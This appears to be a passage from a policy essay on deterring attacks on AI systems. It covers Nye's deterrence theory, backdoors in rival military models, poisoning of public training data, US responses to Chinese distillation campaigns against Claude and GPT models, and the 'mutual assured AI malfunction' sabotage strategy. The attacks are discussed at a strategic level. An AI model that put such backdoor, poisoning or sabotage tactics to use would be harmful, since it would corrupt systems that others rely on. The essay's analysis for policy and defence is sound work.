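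A defence can deter attacks by making them expensive, even if somebody will eventually beat it. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of working, an attacker needs 100 attempts on average to succeed. A backup that stops 90 percent of the attacks that get past the first defence raises that to 1,000. At $1,000 per attempt, the average cost of a success rises from $100,000 to $1 million. Many criminals would give up, but a government trying to blind a rival's missile warning system probably would not. Nye similarly expected good defences to stop most unskilled attackers, but not the military and intelligence services of a major power.

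One form of deterrence by denial is to reduce what a successful attack achieves. Nye's example is an armed force that keeps teaching sailors to navigate by the stars in case satellite positioning fails. An army could likewise keep training people to identify targets without software. It could easily advertise this training to rivals, because doing so reveals no weakness.

### When the attacker would suffer too

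Nye illustrates entanglement with an episode from 2009. The Chinese military wanted to sell some of China's dollar holdings to punish the United States for selling weapons to Taiwan. China's central bank pointed out that this would also cost China a great deal, and the government sided with the bank.

A state that poisons public data may harm its own developers if they train on it. Chinese companies that train their models on Claude's answers could copy flaws that a Chinese agency had planted in Claude. American companies may also depend on Chinese models. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* cites a South China Morning Post report that the American company Thinking Machines used a Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, to generate early training data for its Inkling model.

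These ties discourage indiscriminate poisoning more than they discourage backdoors, because a state that plants a backdoor knows the trigger and can filter it out of its own systems. An attacker has no shared stake in a rival's closed military data. Nye also doubted that entanglement would restrain a country as isolated as North Korea. American efforts to cut Chinese companies off from American models may therefore weaken this restraint, since a country that no longer uses a rival's models loses less by corrupting them.

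### Threatening to punish

To punish an attack, a state first has to work out who was responsible, and early guesses can be wrong. Many people blamed Russia for the theft of 76 million addresses from the bank JPMorgan Chase, until American prosecutors identified a criminal gang in 2015.

Nye treats attribution as a matter of degree, because different audiences need different amounts of proof. The victim's government wants to be fairly sure, but it can rely on spies as well as technical evidence. The attacker can deny everything but may not know how much the victim has found out. The public may want to see evidence before it accepts that retaliation is just. After the attack on Sony Pictures in 2014, American officials blamed North Korea but held back some of their evidence, and many technical experts were sceptical. A press leak suggesting that American spies had access to North Korean networks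 reduced doubts but exposed a sensitive source.

The victim of a poisoned model must also show that the failure was not an ordinary fault. Punishment can still deter some attackers, because an agency that plants a backdoor cannot rule out that one of its staff will reveal it.

A deterrent threat also needs a threshold for retaliation, and attackers can stay below it. Poisoning that makes a rival's tank detector slightly less accurate would hardly justify a military response, and the attacker could repeat it. Kunertova inferred from a NATO workshop that visible damage drives escalation. If so, governments may react little until somebody dies. Nye cites the political scientist Jon Lindsay's view that deterrence works where states need it most and usually fails elsewhere.

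Secrecy and deniability favour narrow threats over general ones. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, notes that great powers have struggled to deter malicious cyber activity in general but have had more success deterring specific attacks in particular contexts. In a crisis, a nuclear power could warn a rival that it would treat tampering with its missile warning systems as preparation for a first strike, and the rival would probably believe it. But a government that mistook an ordinary malfunction for tampering and acted on the threat could start the war it wanted to avoid.

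A victim can punish an attacker without identifying them. Nye points out that a victim who publishes an attacker's code lets everyone fix the flaw it exploits, which destroys a weapon that may have cost a lot to develop. A state that finds a backdoor's trigger could likewise publish it so that other users of the model can block it. Publication would hurt the owner of a backdoor far more than the owner of a general evasion method, who can design another pattern.

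### Reveal the weapon or hide it?

A state might prefer to threaten retaliation in kind, but the threat can't deter an adversary who doesn't know about it. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) illustrates the problem with Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*. In the film, the Soviet Union has built a machine that will destroy all life on Earth if anyone attacks the country with nuclear weapons, but it has not told anyone, so the machine deters nobody.

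Revealing a capability can also ruin it. The United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines in the 1960s and kept this secret. After a spy ring told the Soviets, the United States needed years to recover some of the ability.

Green and Long later concluded in *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020) that states are more likely to reveal a secret capability when it could be duplicated and when the opponent may be unable to counter it. The table compares two of their Cold War cases with two kinds of attack on machine learning.

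| Capability | Is it easy to replace? | Can the opponent counter it easily? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CANOPY WING, an alleged American programme to disrupt Soviet command systems** | No | Yes | The United States kept it secret |
| **American interception of Soviet air defence radio** | Yes | No, new procedures and codes would be expensive | The United States revealed it in 1983 to show that Moscow was lying about a Korean airliner it had shot down |
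| **A backdoor in a rival's military model** | No, it may take years of access | Yes, once the rival knows which model to replace | Secrecy preserves the weapon but deters nobody |
| **A general method of evasion** | Yes | Only partly, since retraining stops a narrow range of patterns | Revealing it costs little, but the rival probably knows it already |

A government could announce that it has a backdoor in a rival's drones without saying where. The rival might dismiss this as a bluff, or it might believe the claim and start replacing the drones' models. Demonstrating the backdoor would prove that it exists, but would also make it unusable afterward.

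In *Article Review 145*, a review of Green and Long's article, Holmes (2020) recommends revealing what a weapon can do while hiding how it works. Green and Long describe how the United States apparently did this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, letting the Soviets learn that the technology was real while feeding them false details. This partial secrecy is harder to maintain with a backdoor, because an army that knows only that one of its models has a backdoor can switch to a model from another source, whereas Soviet engineers had to understand stealth before they could defeat it.

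Holmes adds that a weapon nobody has practised with may fail when its owner needs it. The owner of a backdoor can rarely test it on the finished system, and the rival may since have retrained the model. A government might therefore hesitate to base a threat on a weapon it does not fully trust.

Revealing a general method of evasion can support deterrence by denial. An army could show that it can design a new pattern to fool any common recognition model within a day, while keeping secret the patterns it would use in a war. A rival might then buy fewer weapons that depend on such models. But the rival would have little reason to fear evasion as retaliation, because evasion mostly protects the side that uses it.

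A state can usually reveal enough about its nuclear weapons to deter rivals without making the weapons ineffective. An underground test shows other states that a bomb works but doesn't give them a way to stop it. A rival that counts missile silos still has to expect retaliation from submarines it cannot find.

### How the United States answered model extraction

No government is publicly known to have punished another for poisoning a model or planting a backdoor. The closest cases on record involve model extraction by Chinese companies. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of this in 2025, after DeepSeek's cheap R1 model surprised the industry (Semafor, *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks*, 2026).

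Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that by February 2026 three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic traced them through internet addresses, details of the requests and reports from other companies, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Firms Hit Claude with Distillation Attacks, Anthropic Warns*. When Anthropic released a new model, one of the developers, MiniMax, redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours, according to iTnews' *Chinese AI companies 'distilled' Claude to improve own models, Anthropic says*.

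The US government promised a crackdown in April (Associated Press, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese firms 'exploiting' U.S. AI models*, 2026). A bill called the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would require officials to identify Chinese and Russian offenders and consider sanctioning them or adding them to the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies. The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* also reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information to detect model extraction.

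A House committee had approved the bill by late July, but critics objected to how it defines an offence, as 何 (2026) reports in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*. They said it relies heavily on breaches of companies' terms of service, which differ between companies and can change at any time. It could also put a company on a public list of offenders based on its American competitors' claims. The critics would limit the bill to systematic extraction through deliberately fraudulent accounts and require a public summary of the evidence in each case. These changes would also improve deterrence, because a company can avoid a penalty only if it knows which conduct is penalised.

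American officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against theft of intellectual property, but promised nothing concrete. Later that month Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly threatened sanctions, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation carried by The Straits Times.

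In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies by name in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. They also said that extraction had continued well after the first accusations, and that the developer Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by the middle of 2026. According to Tom's Hardware, China rejected the claims and threatened countermeasures if the United States used them to hold back Chinese AI.

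The agencies advised American companies to "subtly alter responses" to suspected extractors so that the answers would be less useful. This is a defensive form of data poisoning, which the extractor can avoid by stopping. But a general ban on poisoning other countries' models could forbid it. The agencies also noted that Chinese companies already run quality checks to detect such measures.

Penalties for extraction itself came slowly. By mid-October, the Commerce Department had not put any company on the Entity List over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). A month later, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) still urged Congress to pass the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. Another bill, introduced in October, would only have the government and companies write voluntary standards for detecting and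 preventing extraction (*US bill names N. Korea, Iran among countries of concern*, The Korea Times, 2026).

A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November may hurt Chinese developers more. It restricts overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. Operators that already do so need permission to continue after 17 February 2027, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). But the rule applies whether or not a customer has extracted anything, so it gives companies no reason to stop and may even make extraction more attractive as a substitute for computing power.

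Making attacks harder seems to have worked better than threatening attackers. Z.AI missed its November target for a new flagship model, and a person familiar with the matter blamed this partly on increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Zhou reports that one of Anthropic's safeguards makes it harder to extract Claude's reasoning by stopping users from editing a conversation's history.

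Extraction has not stopped. Tom's Hardware reports that foreign developers also buy logs of conversations that other people held through legitimate accounts, which providers can hardly prevent. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents and found that training on American models' answers had spread from universities into ordinary industry, though much of this may be lawful. The pressure may still have had some effect, since Chinese developers have asked their regulator how to distinguish ordinary use from organised collection.

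Sources disagree about how much American companies have lost to distillation. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one of several factors, along with better engineering and data. Moonshot, one of the accused companies, told Chinese media that the gains in its Kimi K3 model came from changes to the model's design, according to VOA.

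### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Some strategists would use the threat of attacks on AI projects to deter states from seeking sole dominance in AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, in which any state's aggressive bid for such dominance leads its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that AI projects are easy enough to sabotage that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

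The rivals would have reason to act because the winner might use its AI to dominate everyone else or might lose control of it. They could start by spying on the project. If it looked dangerous, they could secretly corrupt its training data or parameters so that the finished model performed worse than its developers expected. They could then move on to open cyberattacks on power or cooling, and bomb the data centres as a last resort. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to make these steps clear to each other in advance, build data centres far from cities, and distinguish projects that threaten the balance from ordinary uses of AI.

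Lonergan doubts that states can deter the development of a technology that nobody can yet describe well. A threat has to specify what would trigger it, and there is no reliable sign that a project is approaching a decisive advantage. Capability may grow gradually, with no clear line to cross, and a state that builds a very capable model still has to work it into its armed forces. If governments believe that success would bring a huge advantage, they may go ahead whatever their rivals threaten. But Lonergan accepts that threats against data centres, energy supplies or access to chips might influence a rival's decisions.

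Deterrence also requires reassurance, because a state has no reason to hold back if its rivals will attack it anyway. A government that cannot tell which projects would provoke an attack may expect sabotage even of ordinary ones. It may also blame its rivals when a training run fails without any interference.

Barnett and Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who favour an international halt to the most advanced AI development, raise a different objection in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). They point out that this kind of deterrence needs security strong enough to keep criminals and terrorists from stealing the models but weak enough for rival states to watch and sabotage the projects. This is probably true while training takes thousands of advanced chips, but it could change. Barnett and Scher also rate the risk of war as high. The ABM Treaty was similar in that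 both superpowers agreed to remain vulnerable to each other's missiles. But it limited large sites that satellites could count, whereas no agreement stops an AI company from improving its security.

Secret sabotage is a poor way to send a message. If the sabotage works unnoticed, the rival blames its own engineers and tries again. If the rival notices, it learns how the saboteurs got in and may strengthen its defences. Open attacks on power stations and data centres send a clearer message, but they are much more likely to provoke a war.

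A ban on poisoning and backdoors would conflict with MAIM because it would remove some of the quieter ways to sabotage a rival's project, leaving states that feared the project with spying, cutting its power or bombing it. States could avoid the conflict by banning only attacks on nuclear warning systems, hospitals and similar targets. A ban on poisoning shared data might also be compatible with MAIM if saboteurs could reach a rival's project from the inside. Poisoning the public web to stop one project would harm every developer that trains on it, including the saboteur's own.
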